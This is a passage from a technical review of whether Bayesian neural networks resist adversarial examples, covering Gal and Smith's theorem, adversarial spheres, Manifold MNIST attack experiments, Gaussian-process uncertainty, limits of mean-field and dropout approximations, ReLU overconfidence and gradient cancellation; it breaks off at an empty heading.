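For an input outside all the balls,

H(p(x)) ≥ I(y; w | x, D) > H(ε)

The first inequality holds because mutual information is only one part of total entropy, and the second is the uncertainty premise. The entropy of a two-class prediction is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so an entropy above H(ε) means p lies between ε and 1 − ε. The prediction is therefore not confident, so the input cannot be adversarial. Every input is either inside a ball or outside them all, so there are no adversarial examples.

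The definitions need a small change, because no continuous network trained on both classes can satisfy them. Just inside the edge of a ball around a point of class 1, p is above 0.9. By continuity it is at least 0.9 on the edge, so the entropy there is at most 0.325. The premise requires the mutual information to exceed 0.325 from the edge outward, but mutual information is never larger than entropy. Setting the threshold for confidence higher than the one that defines the balls solves the problem. For example, if the balls are still defined by a probability of 0.9 but only predictions above 0.95 count as confident, the mutual information outside the balls has to exceed only 0.199, and the proof holds.

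### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A model that was uncertain about everything except its training images would be safe from confident errors but useless. The invariance premise is meant to prevent this, and Gal and Smith explain it with a data set from *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The label-preserving transformations are known because rotating a point about the centre keeps it on its sphere.

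Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent, returning to the sphere after each step, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. The errors Gilmer and colleagues found lie on the data distribution, so a method that detects unfamiliar inputs would have no basis for flagging them.

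High-dimensional geometry makes such errors hard to avoid. If any model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent puts the nearest error at an average distance of at most 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises this limit only to 0.23.

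Gal and Smith compare what four idealised networks would do.

| Network | On the spheres | Off the spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without rotation invariance | Can have errors close to correctly classified points | Can be confident anywhere |
| Ordinary, with rotation invariance | Correct everywhere after one training point per sphere | Can be confident at any untrained radius |
| Bayesian, without rotation invariance | Correct at the training points, unsure almost everywhere else | Unsure |
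| Bayesian, with rotation invariance | Correct everywhere after one training point per sphere | Unsure |

The output of a rotation-invariant network depends only on the distance from the centre, so one training example at radius 1 and one at radius 1.3 are enough to determine its output everywhere on both spheres. An ordinary network may also be confident at radius 5, though these examples don't determine the output there. Gal and Smith considered adding a "don't know" class but point out that it would need training examples at infinitely many radii. They instead expect a Bayesian network to show uncertainty far from the data through disagreement among the networks it averages over.

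The Bayesian network without the invariance is safe only because it makes confident predictions for almost no inputs. The gap between the spheres is 0.3, so a ball around a training point with a larger radius would include points of the other class. Even if each of 50 million training points had a ball of radius 0.3, together they would cover less than one part in 10²⁵⁰ of the spheres. Unlike this idealised network, a real Bayesian network would generalise between its training points. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports that when networks sampled with HMC have adversarial examples, these tend to have high uncertainty.

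### How much the theorem establishes

The uncertainty premise nearly contains the theorem's conclusion. Under that premise, the model is unsure everywhere outside the balls, and the conclusion is that it is not confident there. The proof adds only that a continuous function changes little over a short enough distance.

The argument also does not depend on Bayes' rule. Gal and Smith point out that it works for any model that has the right invariances and can signal that an input is far from the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier that gives no answer beyond a certain distance would qualify. They prefer the Bayesian version partly because a single cut-off on distance treats dense and sparse regions alike, whereas a threshold on probability can adapt to them. The hope behind the Bayesian version is thus that averaging over a posterior produces the required uncertainty without anyone designing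 it in.

Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that an idealised Bayesian network exists, and that not every architecture can satisfy their definition, but they offer examples that come close. As a Bayesian network with one hidden layer and sine activations gets wider, it converges to a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) whose uncertainty rises away from the data. They also cite similar observations for deep networks with the more common ReLU activation. They concede, however, that in other Gaussian processes the uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all. Whether the priors used in practice meet the premise is a separate question.

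A proper Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior cannot meet the perfect-fit premise exactly. A network with finite weights never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, and the posterior always assigns some probability to networks that misclassify training points. This is a minor problem, because the proof requires only an averaged prediction above 1 − ε at each training point.

The size of the balls matters more. Continuity guarantees that each ball has some radius, but sets no minimum. If p changes by at most L per unit of distance, the radius is at least ε/L, which for ε = 0.1 and L = 50 is 0.002. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8. If the balls are tiny, the uncertainty premise would require the model to be uncertain about a familiar digit after the slightest scanner noise. If they are large enough to include such noise, the model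 must also classify the digit correctly after every deliberate change of the same length, which is robustness in the ordinary sense. Gal and Smith suggest that the function's steepness and its uncertainty may be related, but do not derive a relation.

Gal and Smith could answer that the invariance premise deals with harmless variation, because it gives every noisy copy a ball of its own. Read literally, though, the premise covers every transformation that preserves the correct label, including an attacker's invisible change to a picture of a cat, so a network that satisfied it would be robust to such attacks by assumption. They seem to have a narrower set in mind, since their examples are shifts and local deformations, but then the theorem guarantees only that the model will be unsure about inputs changed in any other way.

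Gal and Smith acknowledge that nobody can list the label-preserving transformations for real images, so they propose judging invariance by test accuracy. They argue that if a model has zero expected error and the data are unambiguous, it must be invariant to these transformations almost everywhere. As evidence that real networks come close, they cite a dropout network with over 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and the low uncertainty of image classifiers on ordinary test images.

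High test accuracy is weak evidence for the invariance that the theorem needs, even on real images. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions too rare to affect the expected error, and attackers look for these inputs. The network on the spheres made no errors on 20 million test points but still had errors close to typical inputs. Robustness may be easier to achieve on real images, since they are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

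### Digits with a known density

The theorem leaves open whether any real network comes close to its ideal, so Gal and Smith tested whether HMC's uncertainty rises where data are scarce. The test requires the true probability density of the images, which nobody knows for real photographs or digits. They therefore made a synthetic set, Manifold MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, to compress each MNIST digit to two numbers and rebuild the image from them. On this two-dimensional map, they placed a small Gaussian bump at the position of every 0, 1 and 4, and used the sum of the bumps as the true density. They then drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into training images. Some of these images are ambiguous, so the set violates the theorem's first premise.

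They first attacked an ordinary small convolutional network with a fast gradient method. The density of the images fell as the attack went on, even while they still looked like the originals. They then used HMC to sample from the posterior of a Bayesian network with the same kind of architecture, and measured its mutual information on images decoded from a regular grid over the map. Mutual information was high where the density was low, as it must be for the argument to hold. But every image on the grid comes from the decoder, so the test covers only a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and an attacker can change the pixels in ways that move an image off that surface.

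For a direct test, Gal and Smith used the momentum iterative method (MIM), an attack that takes repeated steps along a running average of past gradients. MIM had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. The table gives the share of test images whose label changed and the average entropy of the predictions.

| Size of change | Measure | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Standard network, attack | Standard network, noise |
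|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Labels changed | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Average entropy | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | Labels changed | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | Average entropy | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack hardly did better than noise against HMC, but at the larger size, 0.2, it nearly always fooled the standard network. The entropies show that the standard network was very confident in its predictions at that size, while HMC had become much less certain.

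Random noise also changed more of HMC's labels than the standard network's, 23 per cent against 3 per cent at the larger size. HMC's entropy was almost as high under noise as under attack, so entropy would be a poor way to tell an attack from noise caused by a bad scanner. The averages also do not show whether the misclassified images were the uncertain ones. The theorem predicts that they would be, but testing this would require the share of images that received a confident wrong label.

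### One posterior sample per step

The attack on HMC was probably weaker than it could have been. At each gradient step, Gal and Smith drew one new network from the posterior and followed its gradient. They describe this as approximating the infinite ensemble that an idealised Bayesian network averages over, but a single network's gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient. Suppose the sampled networks' gradients for one pixel are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. One sample then has the right sign 54 per cent of the time, while the mean of 100 samples has the right sign 84 per cent of the time.

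Gal and Smith chose the method partly because earlier work had shown that it copes with noisy gradients. Its running average reduces the noise by combining several steps, but does not correct the attack's objective. Each step follows the gradient of one sampled network's loss, so on average the attack raises the mean of the separate losses instead of the loss of the averaged prediction, which makes the attack weaker.

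In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Smith (2022) acknowledges that HMC may have been harder to attack because the gradients were noisy. The success rates of 0.14 and 0.32 are therefore lower bounds on how often an attacker could succeed. A stronger test would average the predictions of many samples before computing each gradient, and Feng and colleagues later attacked the averaged prediction.

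### Where dropout is wrongly confident

Gal and Smith also compared HMC with Monte Carlo dropout on the real MNIST digits, again using a two-dimensional map. The two methods' mutual information was correlated, but dropout had "holes", regions far from the data where its mutual information was zero but HMC's was not. Images decoded from these regions looked like garbage, and the dropout network classified some of them with high confidence.

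The holes led to an attack that needs no gradients, so noisy gradients cannot hinder it. The attacker measures the model's uncertainty at each point of a grid over the map, then decodes the points farthest from the training data that still have low mutual information. In a trial, 76 per cent of the images from this attack received a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60 per cent for a gradient attack. The trial used only 15 images, so the difference between the attacks means little, but the results do confirm that the holes exist.

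If the true posterior has high uncertainty in these regions, dropout loses it by approximating the posterior badly. Gal and Smith tried to recover this uncertainty by training several dropout networks from different random starts and pooling their predictions. This filled some of the holes and brought the mutual information closer to that of HMC. An ensemble of networks without dropout had more holes than the dropout ensemble. On MNIST, pooling four dropout networks reduced the success rate of MIM from 0.37 to 0.26 for changes of 0.1, and from 0.91 to 0.79 for changes of 0.175.

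They repeated the comparison on photographs of cats and dogs, using a larger convolutional network that learned its own dropout rates and mutual information to flag attacked images. The AUROC was 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five, or 0.61 and 0.74 when counting only the attacks that changed the label. It is unclear how hard this test was, because the attack is given as a fast gradient method in the text but as the stronger MIM in the caption to the results. Neither attack is designed to keep the mutual information low. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to do this, as later attacks on dropout-based detection did.

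The improvement is consistent with the idea that a surrogate becomes more robust as it approximates the posterior more closely, but does not prove it. The ensemble also contained more independently trained networks, and averaging more networks can help whether or not they approximate a posterior. Smith adds that pooling dropout networks is not guaranteed to improve the approximation, because whether it does depends on much the same conditions as for deep ensembles.

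Dropout looks less protective in another experiment in his thesis. Smith retrained the end of a large image network on the cats and dogs, with dropout in the new part, and attacked it with MIM at the smaller of two sizes. The attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time with dropout on during prediction and 74 per cent with it off. Mutual information detected the attacked images with an AUROC of 0.66, but total entropy scored only 0.05 because the model was more certain about attacked images than about natural ones. Much of this is due to the attack itself, which lowers the entropy by making the wrong class more probable. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so if an attack makes the averaged prediction confident enough, neither measure can detect it.

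By 2022, Smith was calling the 2018 paper a draft. In his thesis, he keeps the experiments but drops most of the theoretical argument, which he notes was not his contribution. He finds two explanations for adversarial examples most plausible. One is that networks extrapolate too confidently into regions with little data, in which case better inference or a different architecture might largely solve the problem. The other is that errors close to typical inputs come from high-dimensional geometry, as on the two spheres, and may be unavoidable for any model that sorts images into a few classes. He thinks the lack of progress on practical defences suggests that geometry plays at least a significant part.

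## Whether posterior uncertainty does rise away from the data

Gal and Smith's theorem assumes that plausible networks disagree about inputs far from the training data. Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee this. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give a counterexample in which the model contains only two functions, g and h, whose outputs differ at every input. If g generates the data, the data soon rule out h. The posterior then contains only g, so there is no disagreement at any input, even one far from the training data.

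Many of the functions a neural network can represent fit the training data. Whether they disagree away from the data depends on how probable each was under the prior. This is hard to work out for an ordinary network, but there is a formula for an infinitely wide one.

### The wide-network limit

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, the process is completely determined by its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

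Take a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ(x))

Here aⱼ(x) is the input to unit j, h is the activation function, vⱼ is an output weight and b is the output bias. Let the prior give each vⱼ a mean of zero and a variance of σ_w²/H, and let b have variance σ_b². The output is then a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as H grows. The kernel of the limiting process is

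k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(a(x)) h(a(x′))]

Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two groups extended it to deeper networks in 2018 by computing each layer's kernel from that of the layer below. The kernel depends on the architecture through h and the number of layers, and on the prior through the variances.

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance s², the posterior of this limiting network needs no sampling. Its variance at a new input x* is

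V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*

where K contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and k* those between x* and each training input. The first term is the uncertainty before any data arrive, and the second is the amount that the data remove. V measures how much the plausible functions disagree, as mutual information does for a classifier. The training labels do not appear in the formula. With the kernel and noise fixed, V depends only on where the training inputs lie.

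### Two kernels compared on two clusters

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, used this formula to test the premise without any error from approximate inference. Their baseline was the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), where l is a length scale. Under this kernel the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training point reduces the variance only nearby. They liken the second term of the formula to a density estimate that places a small bump on every data point. The remaining uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the data, which is what Gal and Smith need for their argument.

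Most networks use the ReLU activation, h(a) = max(0, a), and their kernel is quite different. For one hidden layer and d input dimensions it is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(c(x, x) c(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

with c(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d and cos θ = c(x, x′)/√(c(x, x) c(x′, x′)). It depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, and its prior variance grows with length. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that the comparison with a density estimate fails for this kernel, because the prior variance is not constant and the covariance does not follow distance.

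A small calculation shows the effect. One of their data sets has two round clusters in the plane, centred on (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Suppose there is one training point at each centre. With their settings (a noise variance of 0.02 and l = σ_w² = σ_b² = 1), the formula gives these variances.

| New input | Distance from nearest training point | Squared-exponential kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
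| (2, 2), a training point | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (3, 1), at the edge of a cluster | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| (0, 0), midway between the clusters | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| (6, 6), well outside both | 5.7 | 1.00 | 2.83 |

About one in seven of a cluster's own points lies farther from its centre than (3, 1), but only about one in 3,000 lies as far away as the origin. The squared-exponential kernel correctly assigns more uncertainty to the origin than to (3, 1). The ReLU kernel does the reverse, so any threshold that flags the origin also flags (3, 1). Under the ReLU kernel, the data reduce the prior variance from 4 to 0.48 at (3, 1) and from 1.5 to 0.36 at the origin. Dividing by the prior variance would put these two inputs in the right order, with 12 per cent remaining at (3, 1) and 24 per cent at the origin, but (6, 6) would then have only 15 per cent remaining and look almost as familiar as (3,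 1).

D'Angelo and Henning mapped the uncertainty for 20 training points from the same clusters and also judged the ReLU kernel less suitable. On a second data set of two concentric rings, the ReLU networks' uncertainty did not rise in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings. They then sampled finite networks with HMC, and the uncertainty maps resembled those of the infinite networks even at moderate widths. When they turned the two clusters into a classification task, ReLU networks sampled with HMC similarly agreed with one another in regions without data.

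These are two-dimensional problems, and the ranking of the kernels does not hold for images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 MNIST images of two digits and used the variance to detect either other digits or clothing from FashionMNIST. The ReLU kernel had an AUROC of 0.884 for digits and 0.995 for clothing. The squared-exponential kernel had 0.892 and 0.979 at a length scale of 5, but only 0.849 and 0.893 at a length scale of 1. Some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some new images of the two training digits, so the squared-exponential kernel cannot separate the two groups at any length scale.

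The ReLU kernel's uncertainty can be low away from the data, despite its good score on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning found that it was much less uncertain about one picture of clothing than about one of the familiar digits. They also searched flat slices of the image space for the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, and these barely looked like digits. An AUROC for one chosen set of unfamiliar images would not reveal these regions of low uncertainty.

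### Choosing the prior over functions

Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the prior over functions as well as on exact inference. If the prior is unsuitable, even a perfect HMC run will sample from a posterior that is unsuitable for this task. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with one network and two priors on its weights, only one of which reduces the variance as the layers get wider. Both posteriors fit a one-dimensional data set well, but their uncertainties differ greatly away from the data.

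For small problems, choosing a better prior can make uncertainty rise away from the data. A wide network with cosine activations has a kernel close to the squared exponential, and D'Angelo and Henning found that its uncertainty rose away from both clusters of data much as it does with the squared exponential kernel. A network of radial basis functions, units that respond only near a centre, behaves similarly as long as the inputs are not too far from the origin.

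Other researchers keep the usual architecture and change the prior instead. Since 2017, several groups have either adjusted the prior on the weights to mimic a chosen Gaussian process, or put the prior directly on functions when approximating the posterior. The ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues provably reproduces a target Gaussian process as the network grows. D'Angelo and Henning accept that such methods encode useful knowledge, but point out that they all enforce the desired behaviour only on a set of inputs chosen in advance. They show that functions drawn from a ridgelet prior match the target inside the chosen interval and depart from it outside. Having to list the unfamiliar inputs beforehand is close to training on them, which can be done without a posterior.

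Recognising unfamiliar inputs also conflicts with generalising to them. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with two priors. A prior that favours periodic functions gave a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared exponential, but the model remained confident far outside the range of the data. That confidence is correct if the wave continues. The more a prior constrains how a pattern extends, the less its user can rely on uncertainty to show where the data end.

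Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new input. They observe that an unlabelled input x* does not change the posterior over the weights in an ordinary Bayesian neural network. Their prior sums the log probabilities that a network gives to every possible label, for both x* and the training inputs, and favours networks with a high total. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for x* add −1.39 to the total, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 add −4.62. The prior therefore pushes the predicted probabilities for x* towards equality, and the labelled data counteract this where they can.

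Slavutsky and Blei argue that distance from the training data alone is a poor guide to uncertainty. If all the training points lie near the boundary between two classes, a simple classifier can locate the boundary and handle distant points well. If they all lie at the extremes, the classifier may fail in the middle. Their method learns which changes in the inputs matter by training on small random subsamples of the data, each with a slightly different mix of inputs. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under covariate shift. Their model is a surrogate because they fit an independent Gaussian to the weights of the last layer. Its advantage comes from a redesigned prior, not from a closer approximation to the usual posterior.

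A prior has the most influence when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian and four non-Bayesian scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. This supports using Bayesian networks with small training sets, but a network can detect unfamiliar inputs better on average and still have the regions of false confidence that D'Angelo and Henning found.

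### What approximations do between two clusters

Even if the exact posterior has suitable uncertainty, a surrogate may be unable to reproduce the shape of that uncertainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their two theorems are about the variance V of the output at a point r on the line segment between two inputs p and q.

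- For a mean-field Gaussian, V(r) ≤ V(p) + V(q) if the segment passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than both p and q. The same bound holds if the segment crosses one of the planes on which an input coordinate is zero at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both ends.
- For Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs switched on, V is a convex function of the input. On any segment it is therefore at most the larger of V(p) and V(q).

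In the example with two training points, the segment from (2, 2) to (−2, −2) passes through the origin, and the variance at each end is 0.02. A mean-field network that matches those values can have a variance of at most 0.04 at the origin, and a dropout network at most 0.02. The exact posterior of the infinitely wide ReLU network has a variance of 0.36 there. The ReLU prior already gives too little uncertainty at the origin compared with the cluster's edge, and the mean-field and dropout networks would remove most of that uncertainty.

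The dropout proof is short. With the first layer fixed, each hidden unit receives a linear function aᵢ(x) of the input, and the output weights wᵢ vary independently, so

V[f(x)] = Σᵢ V[wᵢ] max(0, aᵢ(x))² + V[b]

Each squared term is flat and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is convex, so it cannot be high between two points where it is low. In a mean-field network the first layer varies too, which adds a term that is not convex but still obeys the weaker bound. In the exact posterior the weights are correlated, and negative correlations can cancel the variance at the data while leaving it high in between. This cannot happen when the weights are independent. Changing the optimiser or the prior does not help, because the theorems hold for every setting of the approximation's parameters.

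Foong and colleagues checked that the exact posterior does not share the defect. On two clusters of points in the plane, HMC and the limiting Gaussian process gave almost identical answers, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The surrogates, mean-field inference and dropout, were as confident between the clusters as at them.

Foong and colleagues proved that the obstacle disappears in principle with two hidden layers, because both approximations can then match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired on a bounded region. Their mean-field construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. One computes the desired mean, and the other computes the desired standard deviation, which is multiplied by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

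In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) defend mean-field inference in deep networks. They agree that it can be a poor approximation in networks with one hidden layer, but argue that deeper networks create correlations even when their weights are independent. Suppose a, b and c are independent weights and a signal passes through two paths with strengths ac and bc. Both paths share c, so their strengths are correlated. They show that in a network without activation functions, three layers of independent weights are enough to correlate every pair of entries in the product of the weight matrices. They also prove that with two sufficiently wide hidden layers, some mean-field distribution matches the exact posterior predictive as closely as desired.

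They acknowledge that variational inference might not find that distribution. To measure how much assuming independence worsens the approximation, they used HMC to sample from the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights. They then fitted two Gaussians to one region of each posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. The gap in quality was large for shallow networks but almost zero for deeper ones. In networks trained on ImageNet, approximations with and without correlations also had similar accuracy.

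Foong and colleagues answer that these tests do not measure uncertainty between clusters of data. A Gaussian that fits one region of weights well may still predict badly there, and accuracy on ImageNet's test images is measured on inputs similar to the training data. They compared predictions at 300 points along a line between two clusters, using the limiting Gaussian process as the reference. Mean-field inference and dropout often understated the standard deviation in the gap by a factor of about ten, and adding layers did not help. When they started the optimisation from a solution with the right uncertainty, it moved to one with the wrong uncertainty. The variational objective must therefore cause at least part of the problem.

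Foong and colleagues have the better evidence on small regression problems, where a reliable reference exists. Nobody has an equally reliable reference for a large image classifier, so it is unknown whether the same defect occurs in one.

This defect can harm active learning, in which the inputs a model is least certain about are labelled next. Foong and colleagues tested this on 11,934 measurements of ship engines, starting with five labels and adding 50. With the limiting Gaussian process, choosing inputs by uncertainty instead of at random cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04. With a mean-field network with one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, because the network never selected inputs from several clusters near the centre of the data and kept selecting from the outer ones. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random.

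### Confidence far from the data

Far from the training data, an ordinary ReLU classifier can become more confident, whereas a Bayesian user hopes that it will become less so. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each, so a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region. There, the gap between the leading class's score and the others grows linearly with distance, and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. The only condition is that no two classes have the same slopes in that region. Dividing all the scores by a large constant only increases the distance at which the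 network becomes overconfident.

This seems to conflict with the large variance of the ReLU kernel at (6, 6), but a classifier's confidence depends on the mean of its score as well as on the spread. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed what happens when both grow. They keep all layers but the last fixed, so that the network turns an input into features φ, and put a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ on the last layer's weights. For two classes, the averaged probability is approximately σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

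z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the numerator and denominator of z both grow in proportion to distance, so z approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

With a single feature equal to the distance, and a weight with mean 2 and variance 1, the ordinary network's confidence at distance 1 is 0.88 and the Bayesian network's is 0.84. At distance 10, the ordinary network's confidence is almost 1, while the Bayesian network's is 0.96 and rises no further. The method does not change the predicted labels, and it works on a network that is already trained.

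This only partly fixes overconfidence far from the data. A ceiling of 0.96 is still high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data, and a smaller variance moves it closer to 1. With the Laplace approximation, a larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also lowers it on familiar inputs. The theorem covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues report that the method also helps with more. Because the theorem holds for any Gaussian on the weights, whether or not it approximates a posterior, a network can have this limit on its confidence without getting it from the posterior.

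*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the ceiling by adding a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many further ReLU features. The variance of the score then grows with the cube of the distance instead of its square. The denominator of z therefore grows faster than the numerator, so z falls towards zero and the probability of each class approaches one half. Predictions near the data hardly change.

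These results describe inputs that move arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 stays even closer to the original image, so uncertainty far from the data gives no protection against such an attack.

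## The argument from gradients that cancel

Another argument for robustness does apply to small changes, which leave an input close to the training data. Each plausible network is vulnerable to changes in particular directions, and if these directions differ from network to network, averaging the networks' gradients over the posterior may cancel them out. The average would then have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, made this argument for very wide networks with very large training sets. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved the central step, which they say was only a conjecture in the earlier paper. The journal version of April 2025 contains the same theorems.

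### Steep only off the data

Suppose the inputs lie on a data manifold M, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. Suppose also that a network gives the right output everywhere on M, so its loss there is zero. The loss then stays at zero as the input moves along M, so its gradient along M is zero, and any gradient that remains must point off M. If M filled the whole space around an input, no such direction would exist, and a gradient-based attack would fail. Bortolussi and colleagues note that a low-dimensional M is therefore necessary but not sufficient for vulnerability.

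The training labels don't determine how the output should change off M. For example, if M is the line x₂ = 0 in the plane and f(x₁) is the right output on it, then f(x₁) + vx₂ and f(x₁) − vx₂ are both right everywhere on M, but their slopes off it are v and −v. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that, for any smooth closed manifold M and any slope v off it at a given point, some infinitely wide network fits the data with slope v and another fits them equally well with slope −v. The proof uses the known facts that a smooth function on M extends to the whole space with any chosen slopes off M, and that a wide enough network can approximate both a smooth function and its gradient. A single network can therefore be perfectly accurate and still be extremely steep off the data.

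Carbone and colleagues concluded that these opposites cancel. Networks that agree on M have the same likelihood, so under an uninformative prior they should count equally in the posterior. But even if every network has an opposite, the two groups need not be equally large. If the settings with slope +1 have a total posterior probability of 0.9 and those with slope −1 have 0.1, the average slope is 0.8. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge this, stressing that cancellation requires the two sets of weights to have the same total probability and that averaging accurate networks under an arbitrary distribution does not ensure it.

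### The theorem and its proof

To fill the gap, Bortolussi and colleagues turned to the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes. Their Theorem 1 concerns a Gaussian process z with mean zero and kernel K, conditioned on any number of training points with Gaussian noise. It has two assumptions:

1. K(x, x′) is a twice differentiable function g of either the dot product x·x′ or the sum Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)ˡ with l > 1.
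2. M is a linear subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin.

Then, at every point x of M, the posterior average of the gradient has no component at right angles to M:

E[∇⊥z(x) | D] = 0

A corollary extends this to infinitely wide Bayesian networks with independent Gaussian priors on the weights and biases.

The proof is short for a dot-product kernel. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values, m(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), whose coefficients α = (K + s²I)⁻¹y depend on the training data but not on x. Let v be a unit vector at right angles to M. The slope of m in that direction is

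v·∇m(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ g′(x·xᵢ) (v·xᵢ)

Every training input lies in M, so v·xᵢ = 0 for each i and the sum is zero. The kernel of a wide ReLU network also depends on the length of x, which adds a term proportional to v·x, but x lies in M, so this term is zero too. In classification the posterior has no closed form, but its mean is still a sum of kernel values with coefficients that do not depend on x, so the same proof works.

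The derivative of K in direction v is the prior covariance between the slope at x and the output at a training input. Since both are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, they are independent. The labels therefore carry no information about the slope, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Bortolussi and colleagues remark that the slope's variance generally does not vanish, and under their assumptions no amount of data reduces it.

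### One feature that is always zero

A model with two features shows what this means for predictions. Suppose that x₂ is zero in every training example and that the first feature of the input under attack contributes 2 to the score for class 1. The total score is then 2 + w₂x₂. The probit link Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the score into a probability, so a score of 2 gives 0.98.

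The prior on w₂ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training always multiplies w₂ by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it and the posterior equals the prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove this for the first-layer weights of any fully connected network, provided that the prior makes them independent of the other weights. Averaging over w₂ gives

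P(class 1) = E[Φ(2 + w₂x₂)] = Φ(2/√(1 + x₂²))

The table compares this exact average with two models that need less computation. The first averages five networks with w₂ = −1.2, −0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, a plausible sample from the posterior. The second is a single network trained with weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights.

| Probability of class 1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 10 |
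|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior average | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Average of five networks | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| One network with weight decay | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The exact average never changes its label, because 2/√(1 + x₂²) is positive however large x₂ becomes, which keeps the probability above one half. The model does lose confidence as x₂ grows, as expected under the argument from uncertainty away from the data.

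### Small ensembles

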